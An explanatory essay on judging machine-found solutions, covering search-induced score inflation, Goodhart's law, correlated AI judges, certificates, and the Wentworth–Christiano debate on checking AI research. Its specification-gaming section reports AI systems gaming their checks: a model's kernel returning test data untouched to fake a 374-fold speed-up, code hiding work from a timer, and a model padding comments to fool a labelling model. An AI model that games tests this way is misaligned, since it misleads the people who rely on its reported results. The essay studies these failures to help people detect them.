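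Participants also became less willing to use any adviser as its role grew. They rejected all three advisers in 12% of choices about consulting one, 27% about letting one draft and 38% about letting one act. For drafting, the third of participants with the strongest preferences between values rejected every adviser 41% of the time, compared with 16% for the third with the weakest.

Park and colleagues inferred each person's favoured decision from the questionnaire rather than asking what they would do. Some participants may therefore have agreed with the adviser that was meant to oppose them. In the second part, participants chose without seeing how the advisers would handle the new tasks, so the greater autonomy may not be the only cause of the change. The dilemmas have no correct answers, so the experiment cannot show whether anyone chose well.

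If the same preference applies to technical problems, people will be more open to a surprising answer when the reasons for it are familiar. Solutions from a wide search may rest on unfamiliar reasons. The unit distance proof, for example, answered a geometry question with number theory that few specialists in the problem knew well. Familiar reasons can make people more willing to consider an unwelcome conclusion, but they can also be given for a false one.

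### When a machine disagrees or withholds advice

People sometimes change their minds when a machine contradicts them. In *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (data-generating process, here the unknown way an AI arrives at its recommendations), Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid (2026) showed 377 people 160 photographs of faces and asked for the probability that each person pictured was over 21. Participants then saw an AI tool's recommendation, either "More likely Over 21" or "More likely Under 21", and could revise their answer. This produced 60,252 pairs of beliefs from before and after the recommendation.

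The tool was right 76.3% of the time. About half of the participants were told that it correctly identified 83% of people over 21 and 70% of those under 21. They revised their beliefs in much the same way as participants who were not told. The last column below shows the result of applying Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability, to each first belief as stated, using those rates.

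| Belief that the person is over 21 | Tool's recommendation | Average belief afterwards | Belief under Bayes' rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | Over 21 | 31.8% | about 7% |
| 97.6% | Under 21 | 77.6% | about 91% |
| about 45% | Over 21 | about 53% | about 69% |
| about 55% | Under 21 | about 47% | about 23% |

People who had been nearly certain moved much further than the formula would have taken them. That may have been sensible. Participants' first beliefs were on the right side of 50% only 61.8% of the time, so they had reason to doubt their own certainty. The people who were unsure are harder to defend. They had almost no opinion to give up, and the tool was right about three times in four, but they moved by only about eight points. (The tool may have been less accurate on the faces that people found hard, which would justify some of their caution.)

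With the tool's help, participants' accuracy rose to 66.2%, but it would have reached 76.3% if they had followthe tool every time. They noticed when the tool sharply contradicted them, but they used its advice too little when they had no firm view of their own.

Constant advice may also make confident people less receptive. In *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues, 2026), 455 people made eight personal finance decisions. For each decision, they chose an option, saw the AI's message and could then change their choice. One group received advice every time, while the other saw "No advice available" on two of the middle four decisions. The researchers then counted how often people switched to the recommended option on the last two decisions, when everyone received advice.

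| Participants | AI always advised | AI sometimes abstained |
|---|---|---|
| Self-rated experts (115) | 38.2% | 53.3% |
| Everyone else (340) | 73.4% | 68.1% |

Self-rated experts were more willing to accept advice when the machine sometimes abstained. Everyone else was less willing, though that drop could be due to chance. The difference between the two effects was statistically significant (p = 0.016), and Wolczynski and colleagues attribute it to mental effort. In their account, people who trust their own judgement have to keep weighing it against the machine's, so they get a rest when it abstains, while people who feel unable to judge for themselves get no rest because they must then decide alone.

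All of the advice was sound, and the researchers withheld it at random, but the instructions said the AI would advise when its input was likely to help. The experts therefore became more receptive to the AI even though the timing of its advice was unrelated to its accuracy. On two decisions, the AI recommended a particular good option to the group that always received advice, even if they had already chosen an equally good one. Those unnecessary corrections may have caused some of the experts' resistance.

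### Accepting too much

The people who did not consider themselves experts accepted about 70% of the final recommendations without ever learning whether the AI was right. This did no harm because the advice was good, but the same habit would have misled them if the advice had been bad. Wolczynski and colleagues cite research in which experienced radiologists were more likely to ignore correct AI advice, especially when it contradicted their first diagnosis, and novices were more likely to follow incorrect advice. Appropriate reliance requires avoiding both errors, and encouraging everyone to trust machines more, or less, would fix one error but worsen the other.

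Admiration can cause the second error, as when Kasparov overrated Deep Blue and resigned a game he could have drawn. People who have watched a machine make several brilliant moves may start to assume that its strange moves are brilliant too. That inference works only if the machine rarely malfunctions, as the RandomBlue example showed. Fluent prose can impress people in a similar way.

People can also give too little scrutiny to a conclusion they welcome. Park and colleagues cite earlier work in which people examined an AI's reasoning less closely when they agreed with its conclusion. Kevin Weil's mistaken announcement about ten Erdős problems may be an example, since the claimed result would have been good news for OpenAI.

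### How Go players absorbed unfamiliar moves

People can learn to use solutions that once looked wrong. *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) analysed more than 5.8 million moves that professional Go players made between 1950 and 2021. After superhuman programs appeared, the players' decisions improved sharply, and they made more moves that nobody had previously recorded. According to *AI makes humans better*, a forum post that relays a report on the study, the share of games containing innovative strategies rose from 62% in 2016 to 88% in 2018.

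Go players had plenty of opportunity to copy AI moves, but copying does not seem to explain all of their improvement. *Measuring Human Adaptation to AI in Decision Making* (2020), which covers 1.3 million moves by Korean professionals, describes how AlphaGo's unorthodox tactics prompted players to discuss and learn from AI strategies. When Shin and colleagues removed every human move that matched the AI's best choice, the quality of the remaining moves still jumped. Some of those moves could have come from a program's other suggestions, but the result suggests that players had learned more than a list of moves to copy.

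The quality measure came from a Go program, so it may be biased towards how programs play. This is a minor concern because programs beat the best people at Go. The cause of the improvement is less certain. Shin and colleagues say only that superhuman AI "may have improved" human decisions, and leave open whether the new moves improved play or merely appeared at the same time.

Go players can learn whether a strange move works by trying it in several games. Someone with an unfamiliar design for a single bridge cannot learn that way, so they have to correct for their reaction to the design before they have any results.

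### Correcting for the reaction

The corrections below are inferences from the experiments, and few have been tested directly on solutions that people could not have found themselves.

The simplest precaution is to judge a solution before learning its source. A colleague can remove the signs of where it came from, and the judge can write down how likely it is to work and what might be wrong with it. If the estimate changes when the judge learns that a machine produced the solution, they can ask whether anything they know about that machine justifies the change. Sometimes the machine's record will justify it. But hiding the source does not remove the penalty for novelty. Boudreau and colleagues' reviewers did not know whose proposals they were reading and still marked down the most novel ones.

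People may object to a solution because they have found an error or because it looks strange. If they have found an error, they can point to something that others can check, such as a step that does not follow, a load that a beam cannot carry or a case in which a rule gives the wrong answer. "Nobody plays there" was true of AlphaGo's move 37 but identified no weakness in it. Customs often exist for reasons that people have forgotten, so an objection of this kind is still a good reason to test the solution hardest where it departs from normal practice. If the solution passes, the objection should lose most of its force.

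Specialist reviewers can help most if they list specific faults as well as giving a score. They are more likely than other reviewers to find real problems, but they also tend to score work in their own field more harshly. A list lets someone else check each complaint.

A judge who welcomes a result can imagine that the same method had produced an answer they disliked and write down the faults they would have looked for. They should then check the actual answer for those faults.

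When a machine has made mistakes, it is useful to compare it with whatever people would use instead. Participants in Dietvorst and colleagues' study could have earned more by choosing the forecaster with the smaller average error. Deciding to compare average errors before looking at the results makes one memorable mistake less likely to determine the choice.

Letting people make small changes to a solution can also make them more willing to use it. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey found this with forecasting algorithms in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2018). But being able to change a solution is no evidence that it is correct, and the changes can introduce errors. A school timetable may still work after a lesson is swapped, but changing one line of a proof can invalidate it, so anyone who alters a machine's solution has to check it again.

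## What choosing the best of many candidates does to its apparent merit

A machine search returns the candidate that its evaluator scored highest, which may be the best one or the one the evaluator overrated most. Trying more candidates increases the chance of finding a good solution, but also of finding one that merely scores well.

### The optimiser's curse

Smith and Winkler (2006) showed in *The Optimizer's Curse* that people who pick the option with the highest estimated value should expect it to fall short of that estimate, even if the estimates are right on average. Suppose three options are all worth exactly zero, and each estimate has a random error that averages zero with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates will average 0.85. The shortfall is smaller when the options differ more in true value, because a clearly better option gets picked whether or not its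 estimate is too high. Smith and Winkler corrected their simulations in 2007 and still found this pattern.

The candidates in a search usually differ in merit as well as luck. Let V be a candidate's true merit and X the evaluator's error. Suppose V and X are independent and each follows a standard normal distribution (a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1). The search sees only the score:

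S = V + X

The variances of independent quantities add, so S has a variance of 2 and a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41. The highest of 100 draws from a standard normal distribution averages 2.51, so the top score among 100 candidates averages about 1.41 × 2.51 = 3.5. V and X have the same distribution and contribute to the score in the same way, so each accounts for half of it on average, and the winner's true merit averages about 1.8.

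| Candidates searched | Winner's average score | Winner's average true merit |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 |
| 100 | 3.5 | 1.8 |
| 10,000 | 5.4 | 2.7 |
| 1,000,000 | 6.9 | 3.4 |

Wider search helps here, since the best of 10,000 candidates is better than the best of 100 by almost a full standard deviation. But the overstatement also grows, from 1.8 to 2.7. Each further gain also takes a larger increase in the number of candidates. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) gives the standard result that the highest of N normal draws averages at most √(2 ln N), which rises very slowly.

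When the error is larger or smaller than the spread in merit, the winner's expected merit is:

score × (variance of merit) / (variance of merit + variance of error)

with the score and merit both measured from the average candidate. If the error's standard deviation is 2 instead of 1, only a fifth of the score reflects merit. The best of 100 candidates then scores 5.6 but is worth 1.1, so the worse evaluator produces the more impressive number. If there is no error, there is nothing to discount. A Hadamard matrix that a computer finds after a trillion failures is still a Hadamard matrix.

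Unfamiliar candidates may need a larger discount, because an evaluator built from experience with familiar ones is likely to be less accurate on them. Suppose the evaluator's error has a standard deviation of 0.5 for familiar designs and 2 for unfamiliar ones, and that the two kinds are equally good on average. A score of 4 then implies a merit of 3.2 for a familiar design but only 0.8 for an unfamiliar one. The discount corrects for the unreliable score, so it no longer applies once someone has tested the design accurately.

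The size of the error is usually unknown, but a producer can estimate it by scoring the same batch twice on separate sets of test questions. If the errors are independent, the correlation between the two sets of scores is the fraction in the formula. A correlation of 0.3 means that 30% of the winner's lead over the average candidate is likely to be real.

Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, measured how much selection inflated the scores of language models that rewrote their own instructions. The system kept a rewrite if it beat the current version on a small set of questions, and they then tested the results on 600 other questions. The final score on the small set was 13 to 20 percentage points too high when the set had 16 questions, and 1 to 5 points too high when it had 256. In a separate analysis with 16 questions, the winners' apparent advantages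 were off by 5.0 points on average, and discounting them by an estimate of the noise cut the average error to 0.6 points.

After the first round, only 4% to 39% of the rewrites were improvements. This makes "keep it if it scores better" a risky rule. If a change lowers true performance by one point, and the test's error has a standard deviation of one point, the change will pass about 16% of the time. When it passes, it will look like a gain of about half a point. A system that makes many such changes can get steadily worse even though every change it keeps is logged as an improvement.

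### When more searching makes the winner worse

The general problem is known as Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart. Its best-known wording is by the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes four forms of the problem, following a classification by David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant. The optimiser's curse is the regressional form, in which the measure and the goal are imperfectly correlated. A coach who picks basketball players by height alone will get a tall team but not the best one. In the extremal form, selection reaches cases so unusual that the correlation no longer holds. *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) summarises the other two. In the causal form, raising the measure does not advance the goal because the measure never caused it, and in the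 adversarial form, someone games the measure.

In the regressional example with normal errors, the winner kept getting better as the search widened. Whether this continues depends on how often the evaluator makes enormous errors. A distribution has heavy tails if extreme values are much more common than in a bell curve. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, proved that if the error is independent of merit and has sufficiently heavier tails, then as the required score rises, the expected merit of the candidates that qualify eventually falls back to that of an average candidate. This happens because an enormous score almost always comes from an enormous error. If the error's tails are light enough and merit has no upper limit, expected merit keeps rising.

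A rare fault in the evaluator has much the same effect. In the example with equal merit and error, suppose one candidate in 1,000 triggers a bug that gives it a score of 100, though it is no better than average. A search of 100 candidates has about a 10% chance of including such a candidate, and the winner's average merit drops from 1.8 to 1.6. With 1,000 candidates, the chance is 63% and the winner's merit averages 0.8. With 10,000, the search is almost certain to hit the bug, and the winner is about as good as a candidate picked at random.

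El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) showed in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* that with some heavy-tailed errors, the highest-scoring candidates tend to have lower merit, so selecting more strictly does harm. They suggest that even if a measure and a goal have a correlation of 0.99, selecting more narrowly than the top 14% can be counterproductive. Safely taking the top 1% could require a correlation of 0.99995. A search that keeps one candidate in a million is far more selective, so a good correlation across ordinary candidates is weak evidence of the winner's merit.

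Heavy tails are not the only danger. Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, considered answers that are either right or wrong, with normally distributed scores. If right answers score higher on average but wrong answers' scores vary more, picking the best of a few answers helps and picking the best of very many hurts. They estimate that the highest wrong score catches up with the highest right score when the number of answers is about:

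n* = exp[(μ_right − μ_wrong)² / 2(σ_wrong − σ_right)²]

where μ is the average score and σ the standard deviation. Suppose right answers average 1 with a standard deviation of 1, and wrong answers average 0. If the wrong answers' standard deviation is 1.25, the turning point is near 3,000 answers. If it is 1.5, the turning point is about 7. A modest change in the evaluator can therefore decide whether a long search is worth running.

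It is less clear how often real evaluators behave this way. Kwa and colleagues sampled tens of thousands of texts and found that the scores from two AI evaluators mostly looked light-tailed, though they doubted that the errors were independent of quality. In robot control, *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) found that as the number of candidate actions grew, selection increasingly favoured actions whose scores were too high. Picking at random from several high scorers instead of taking the top one helped only modestly.

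These calculations also assume that each candidate is drawn independently. When a search builds new candidates from earlier high scorers, and one of those high scorers benefits from a fault in the evaluator, the candidates built from it will tend to benefit from the same fault.

### Cases of specification gaming

Specification gaming means scoring well on the stated goal while failing the intended one. Dharna and colleagues describe an experiment from 2002 in which researchers used an evolutionary search to design an oscillator, a circuit that produces a steady wave. They withheld capacitors, which such a circuit normally needs to keep time. The scoring function rewarded any output signal, and gave more for one close to 25,000 cycles a second and steady over a two-millisecond sample. One circuit earned a nearly perfect score, but when the researchers looked at its output on an oscilloscope,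 the frequency was fluctuating rapidly. The circuit was a radio receiver picking up signals from nearby computers.

In another case, researchers trained an agent to play NetHack, a computer game in which a player explores a dungeon. The agent had to find a character called the Oracle several levels down, and it succeeded 40% of the time on this task, at which earlier methods often failed. The researchers then found that it had stayed on the first level, where it killed and ate a yellow mould that causes hallucinations. Hallucinating makes every monster's appearance change at random, and the program that checked for success recorded a success as soon as a nearby monster looked like the Oracle. Earlier agents had trained in the same environment without finding this trick. The researchers suspected that their agent found it because it explored more effectively, so an evaluator that has worked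 well with weaker searches may still fail with a stronger one.

In a more recent example, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (*KernelBench-Verified*, 2026) asked language models to write faster kernels, the low-level programs that run on graphics processors. One task was ReLU, an operation that replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves other numbers unchanged. The standard test used only numbers between 0 and 1, which ReLU does not change. GPT-5.5 wrote a kernel that recognised the shape of the test data and returned the data untouched. The kernel passed the test with a reported speed-up of 374 times. Zhang and colleagues caught such shortcuts with hidden tests, one of which used negative inputs.

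They also found that the benchmark had compared the models' code with standard software that had a common hardware acceleration switched off. With the hidden tests and a fairer comparison, GPT-5.5's average result fell from 1.43 times the speed of the standard software to 0.88 times. Much of that drop came from the comparison, so an impressive score can be misleading even when the code works correctly.

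Other work on kernels found different tricks. In *CUDA-L1* (2025), 82 of 250 programs moved work to a part of the processor that the timer did not measure, producing a false 18-fold overall speed-up. Users of the code-sharing site GitHub found another trick, in which a program put off the calculation. *SOL-ExecBench* (2026) reports that checks on running code and an AI review of the code together flagged 14.5% of agents' submissions.

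In each case, people found the problem by examining the waveform, the agent's behaviour, the result on different inputs or the code, rather than the score. A very high score can be a reason to make such checks. For example, a 374-fold speed-up on an operation as simple as ReLU is more likely to come from a faulty test than from better code.

### What passing a test shows

Even when nobody games a test, a candidate that passes it can be more likely bad than good. Suppose a search generates 1,000 candidates, of which 10 are good, a base rate of 1%. If the test passes 90% of good candidates and 5% of bad ones, it will pass 9 of the 10 good candidates and about 50 of the 990 bad ones. A candidate that passes therefore has about a 15% chance of being good (9 out of roughly 59).

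Using odds makes it easier to extend this calculation to a second test. Before the first test, the odds that a candidate is good are 10 to 990. A good candidate is 18 times as likely to pass as a bad one (90% ÷ 5%), so a pass multiplies the odds by 18. If a second test has the same error rates and its errors are independent of the first test's, passing it multiplies the odds by 18 again, and the chance that the candidate is good rises to about 77%.

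But if the second test repeats the first one's errors, it passes exactly the same candidates, and the chance stays at 15%. Even if the second test repeats the first result only half the time and is independent the other half, passing both raises the chance to only about 25%.

Two tests are unlikely to be independent if they use the same data, assumptions or method. Running a bridge design through the same simulator twice would repeat any mistake in the simulator's model of steel. Putting weight on a physical scale model could reveal that mistake, though it might miss others.

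### AI reviewers of AI work

Machines produce more candidates than people can review, so producers often use another AI system to check them. Models tend to make the same mistakes, even when they come from different companies, so another company's model is a less independent reviewer than it may appear.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine models from seven families 1,000 pairs of sentences and asked whether one sentence followed from the other, contradicted it or did neither. Kohli counted a model as wrong if it disagreed with the majority of 100 people. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39. The number of independent votes that a panel of k judges is worth is:

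effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × average correlation)

Nine judges with a correlation of 0.39 are equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. Adding more judges with the same correlation could not raise that number above 2.6. The panel's majority was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single model. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas independent judges of the same ability would almost never have been unanimously wrong. Better ways of combining the votes recovered at most 11% of the accuracy lost to correlated errors.

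People disagree about many of the sentence pairs, so some of the models' shared "errors" may be reasonable readings. But Kohli found that differences in difficulty, as measured by human disagreement, explained only a small part of the correlation. The panel also used models such as GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which newer ones have overtaken, though greater ability may not solve the problem. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim et al., 2025) compared over 350 models and found that the larger and more accurate ones had highly correlated errors, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. On one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time.

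AI reviewers can also be too lenient. In *LLM-As-a-Judge Evaluations*, a study from AICET at the National University of Singapore, 14 models judged feedback that AI systems had written on 366 faulty programs by school pupils. The models accepted over 96% of the correct feedback but caught less than 25% of the incorrect feedback. At rates close to those limits, a reviewer is only about 1.3 times as likely to approve correct work as incorrect work. Approval from such a reviewer would raise a candidate's chance of being good from 15% to about 19%, even if the reviewer's errors were independent of the earlier test's.

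An objection from the same reviewer would be stronger evidence than its approval. It would reject about 25% of incorrect work and 4% of correct work, so a rejection is roughly six times as likely for incorrect work. A lenient reviewer is therefore more useful for finding reasons to reject a solution than for certifying it.

What the reviewer sees also matters. Dharna and colleagues describe a system meant to collect programming puzzles covering every combination of skills. One language model wrote the puzzles, and another labelled the skills each puzzle required. When the researchers started the system with only three puzzles, the writing model began adding comments that listed skills its simple code did not need. The labelling model repeated these lists, so the collection looked far more varied than it was. The researchers fixed this by showing the labelling model only the code.

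A person who wants an AI review to add information should withhold the producer's explanation and any earlier verdict from the reviewer, at least at first. Using a model from another company may help a little. A check of a different kind, such as running the code on new inputs or measuring the finished object, is less likely to share the producer's mistakes.

### What to ask the producer

The recipient of a solution can learn a good deal from how the producer found it, starting with the number of candidates tried. That number should include abandoned runs, restarts and versions with other settings. Recipients can't see it when producers publish their successes without the failed attempts.

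In the simple model with normal errors, the number of candidates tried does not change how much to discount a given score. If merit and error have equal spread, half of a score of 3.5 is merit whether the search tried 100 candidates or 10,000. But the recipient rarely knows how large the error is or whether the search produced anything good, and the count helps in judging how high a score could be by luck alone. If every candidate were worthless and the error had a standard deviation of 1, the best of 100 would score about 2.5 and the best of 10,000 about 3.9. A score of 3 would therefore be remarkable for a single attempt but ordinary for a search of 10,000. Trying more candidates also makes the search more likely to run into a rare fault in the evaluator.

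The recipient also needs to know exactly what the evaluator measured, on which inputs and against what comparison. The producer should say whether candidates could affect the scoring, for example by changing a timer or adding comments that a judge would read. Seeing several of the top candidates is useful because any odd feature they all depend on is the first thing to investigate.

Finally, the recipient should ask whether the producer kept the final test out of the search. If the producer ran it on 20 finalists and reported the best result, the test became part of the search. Hu and Tang found that one established program for improving AI instructions overstated its gains by 26 points when it used 16 questions to choose among candidates. Scoring the starting and final versions on 64 questions not used in the search removed the bias on average. Individual results were still off by about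 six points, so a reported gain of five points on a test of that size could easily be no gain.

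## Which solutions are easier to check than to find

Someone who can check a solution directly has much less need to know how a machine found it. If a program reports that 8,051 is 83 × 97, one multiplication can confirm it. Finding those factors by trial division means testing 23 primes, and the gap between finding and checking grows quickly as the numbers get larger. *Asymmetric generation / verification costs* explains that if someone multiplies two 1,000-digit primes, recovering them from the product is practically impossible, but a computer can confirm a correct answer in a split second.

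The two primes are a certificate, which is extra information that lets someone confirm a solution with far less work than it took to find it. A certificate can also show that no better solution exists. Suppose a bakery has four hours of oven time and six bags of flour. A batch of bread takes one hour and one bag and earns £200. A batch of cakes takes one hour and three bags and earns £300. A program recommends three batches of bread and one of cakes, which earns £900.

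To show that no plan does better, the program can price an hour of oven time at £150 and a bag of flour at £50. At those prices, a batch of bread uses £200 of resources and a batch of cakes uses £300, so no batch earns more than its resources are worth. The bakery's whole stock is worth £900 (4 × 150 + 6 × 50), so no plan can earn more than that. The same method works for much larger problems of this kind, where finding the plan may take a powerful computer but a phone could check the prices.

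Showing that a problem has no solution is usually harder, because a failed search may have stopped too soon. But some impossible problems have certificates too. If someone cuts two opposite corners off a chessboard, 31 dominoes cannot cover the remaining 62 squares. Each domino covers one black and one white square, but the two missing corners are the same colour, so 32 squares of one colour and 30 of the other remain.

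### What P ≠ NP would and would not imply

A yes-or-no problem belongs to the class NP if every "yes" answer has a certificate that a computer can check in polynomial time, meaning that the time grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the question. "Can this school fit its lessons into 30 periods without a clash?" is in NP, because a timetable without clashes is a certificate that the answer is yes. The class P contains the problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time without being given a certificate. Every problem in P is also in NP, but most computer scientists believe that some problems in NP are not in P, which is written P ≠ NP.

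If P ≠ NP, then for some problems an algorithm can check any proposed answer in polynomial time, but no algorithm can always find an answer in polynomial time. This is much weaker than the claim that checking is easier than finding in general, which people often cite it to support.

P ≠ NP does not cover problems outside NP. To prove that a Go move wins, a player needs an answer to every reply, an answer to every reply to that, and so on, and nobody knows how to compress this into a short certificate. P ≠ NP also leaves open whether "no" answers have short certificates. A timetable proves that the lessons fit, but if they don't, there may be no short way to show it. Finally, P ≠ NP implies that a particular problem is hard only if that problem is among the hardest in NP, so factoring could still turn out to be easy.

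The definition of NP also assumes that the checker has the certificate. Anyone with a computer can multiply two large primes, but there is no known quick way to tell from the product alone that it has exactly two prime factors. The product is easier to make than to check unless the maker also supplies the primes. Someone who commissions a solution from a machine should therefore ask for a certificate too. The machine may already have the necessary information, and asking for it takes little effort.

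### The Jacobian counterexample

The Jacobian conjecture, which Levent Alpöge disproved in July 2026 with Claude Fable, was about maps that use polynomials to turn one list of numbers into another. A map's Jacobian determinant measures how much it stretches volume near each point. Where the determinant is not zero, the map sends nearby points to different places. According to the conjecture, if the determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere, the map never sends two points to the same place, and another polynomial map can undo it.

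The counterexample fits on three lines:

- first output: (1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy)
- second output: y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy)
- third output: 2x − 3x²y − x³z

To confirm the counterexample, a reader has to check that the determinant is constant and that two different points go to the same place. The determinant is −2 everywhere, and the points (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) all go to (−1/4, 0, 0). For example, the third output for the second point is 2 + 9/2 − 13/2 = 0. Checking the determinant takes more algebra, but it is routine, and *Jacobian conjecture solution* gives short Mathematica code that does the whole check.

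Finding the map was far harder. The mathematician Terence Tao points out in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026) that the determinant of such a map could contain terms up to degree 18, so about 1,300 coefficients have to cancel. But a polynomial of degree seven in three variables has only 120 coefficients to adjust, or 360 for all three outputs. Tao thought it highly unlikely that brute force would find such a map.

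Tao also explained where the map comes from, though nobody needed the explanation to know that the conjecture was false. Multiplying a linear polynomial by a quadratic one gives a cubic. A typical cubic is a product of three linear factors, and any of the three can be the linear polynomial, so three different pairs give the same cubic. The counterexample is a version of this multiplication, although it doesn't look like one, so it sends three points to the same point. Tao still sees no completely satisfactory geometric explanation for one step, but a calculation confirms that it works.

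In *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, another group (Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz, 2026) confirmed the map in Isabelle, a different proof assistant from the one first used. They checked the determinant and the three points, and also proved that the map yields counterexamples in every higher dimension. AI helped them write the proof, but Isabelle checked it.

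The conjecture was unusually easy to refute because it made a claim about infinitely many maps, and one counterexample was enough to disprove it. If it had been true, a machine's proof would have had to cover every map and might have been very long.

### The origin of the NIST seeds

The second case concerns an event that nobody could repeat or observe. In 2000 the US standards body NIST adopted a set of elliptic curves, equations that now secure many web connections. Each curve came with a "seed", a 160-bit number that helps determine one of the curve's coefficients. The National Security Agency (NSA) had supplied the seeds without explaining them, and some people suspected it had tried many seeds until it found a curve with a secret weakness. Anthropic's *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (2026) recounts the best story available before then, in which Jerry Solinas, an NSA employee, remembered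 making the seeds from a joke along the lines of "Give Bob and Jerry a raise".

In October 2026 an internal Claude model found a different answer in under half an hour. According to Infobae's *Un modelo de Claude resolvió en 30 minutos un misterio* (2026), it tested whether the NSA had used an ordinary 1990s random number generator by comparing 34 possible combinations with the published seeds. In several seeds, the top bit of every 32-bit block was zero, as it would be if they came from the generator lrand48. The chance of this pattern arising by luck was 1 in 5,810. If that figure does not already allow for the 34 combinations, the chance that at least one would match this well is nearer 1 in 170, so the pattern is a good clue but not proof.

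The model then reconstructed the generator's internal state and ran the generator backwards to its starting values, which were clock times between May 1997 and April 1998. Anyone can now check the result by running the generator forwards. For P-256, one of the most widely used curves, the starting value is 871696354, the number of seconds from the start of 1970 to 01:52:34 UTC on 16 August 1997. When the generator's output is cut into 20-byte pieces, each piece is a possible seed, and the 1,842nd is the published one.

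Filippo Valsorda, a cryptographer who had offered a reward for the answer three years earlier, checked it in this way. He rewrote the procedure in a different programming language and obtained the published seeds (Valsorda, 2026, *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed*). Enter.co's *Curvas ECDSA* reports ten complete matches of 160 bits each. The period contains about 28 million seconds, and the highest position Valsorda lists is 7,026, so a search of every combination would cover about 200 billion candidates. The probability that any of them would match a given 160-bit seed by chance is less than one in a trillion trillion, so luck cannot explain even one match, despite the size of the search.

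The certificate shows where the seeds came from, but it does not fully resolve the concern that the NSA chose them to weaken the curves. The generator produces about twice as many valid seeds as the NSA published, and Valsorda found no good explanation for the missing ones. No one knows how some of the curves' starting points were chosen, either.

Valsorda argues against a hidden weakness by calculating how much choice the NSA could have had. Even if it could have picked any second in two years and any of the first 16 candidates, it would have had about a billion options, or 30 bits of freedom. The best-known proposal for an attack needed 70 bits, about a trillion times as many options. That rules out the proposed attack and makes others much less plausible, but, unlike rerunning the generator, assessing this argument takes judgement.

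### Wentworth and Christiano on checking in general

Certificates exist for problems that someone has stated exactly. Researchers in AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, disagree about how much easier it is to check a solution than to find one for other problems. If people can check research they could not have done, they can hand much of the work of making AI safe to AI systems.

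John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, thinks people usually cannot spot a solution's flaws without close research. *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (Wentworth, 2024) gives ordinary household things as examples, such as a keyboard, a carpet or a refrigerator. Wentworth believes that close research into any of them would usually reveal flaws that make the owner's life worse and that the owner would have paid to avoid. For example, a desk and screen may hold the neck at a slightly awkward angle. The owner adjusts without noticing, gets a sore neck hours later and may never work out why. Because buyers don't notice such flaws, manufacturers have little reason to fix them. Wentworth expects research done by AI to have similar flaws.

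In a discussion below the post, Wentworth added that most real problems are outside NP. For example, a shopper cannot write down a test that only the best refrigerator for their long-term values would pass. Even a formal proof that a refrigerator was the best would not help, because the shopper could not tell whether the proof's assumptions about those values were right. In another example, 100 workers each make one part of an expensive product that the company can launch only once. If the product fails, the worker who made a connector may never learn whether that connector was at fault.

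Paul Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center, thinks that checking work is typically much easier than producing it. In a 2022 exchange with Wentworth, he gave three examples. A mediocre computer scientist can recognise an important new idea without being able to come up with it. Physicists can confirm that general relativity explains what they observe far more easily than they could have invented it. People who can run experiments on a new processor can tell whether it works, though few of them could build one.

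These claims conflict less than they seem to. Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, objected that Wentworth's post argues that checking isn't easy, while Christiano claims that checking is easier than producing. A refrigerator with hidden flaws is evidence against Christiano's claim only if its owner could build a better one more easily than find the flaws. Another reader pointed out that people can tell a bottle is watertight without knowing how to make one.

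The appeal to NP also supports Wentworth's argument less than it seems to. As one reply noted, choosing a refrigerator is outside NP because nobody has stated it as a mathematical problem, not because it needs too much computation. If the shopper could write a formula that scored every refrigerator correctly, a computer could score them all and pick the best. The shopper lacks a specification, an exact statement of what a solution should achieve.

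The harder disagreement is over producers who might exploit the checker's limits. Wentworth pointed out in 2022 that anyone can write a program that eventually stops, but no general method can determine whether any given program will stop. Christiano answered that the person who commissions a program can reject one that is too tangled to judge, just as someone who asks for a pile of sand more than six inches high and gets one that is 6.000001 inches high can ask for a taller pile.

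Wentworth replied that an adversary would look for flaws that the checker does not notice, so the checker would have no reason to send the work back. Christiano proposed adding a second searcher. It is very hard to tell whether software has a security hole, but usually easy to confirm a hole once someone has pointed it out, so an AI system could look for holes and people would only have to judge the ones it reported. Christiano asked for an example of a hole that people could not confirm even after seeing it. Wentworth thought the lack of examples proved little, since people would not notice most of them. Another participant noted that confirming each reported hole does not show that none remain.

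The dispute is therefore about whether a searcher trying to expose a flaw will usually find it, whether people will understand the flaw, and how much harm a missed flaw would do. A missed flaw in a refrigerator is a nuisance, and the owner can replace the refrigerator. But Wentworth argues that if survival depends on even one property that people cannot check, being able to check the others does not make delegation safe.

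Neither Christiano nor Wentworth has measured how often hidden flaws occur. Wentworth thinks the claim about household goods could be tested, but that this would take deep research into many products. For judging a single solution, though, Christiano's examples are a good guide if the recipient knows what the solution must do, can try it and can refuse it, while Wentworth's are a better guide if the recipient would not know which questions to ask.

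### Making a solution easier to check

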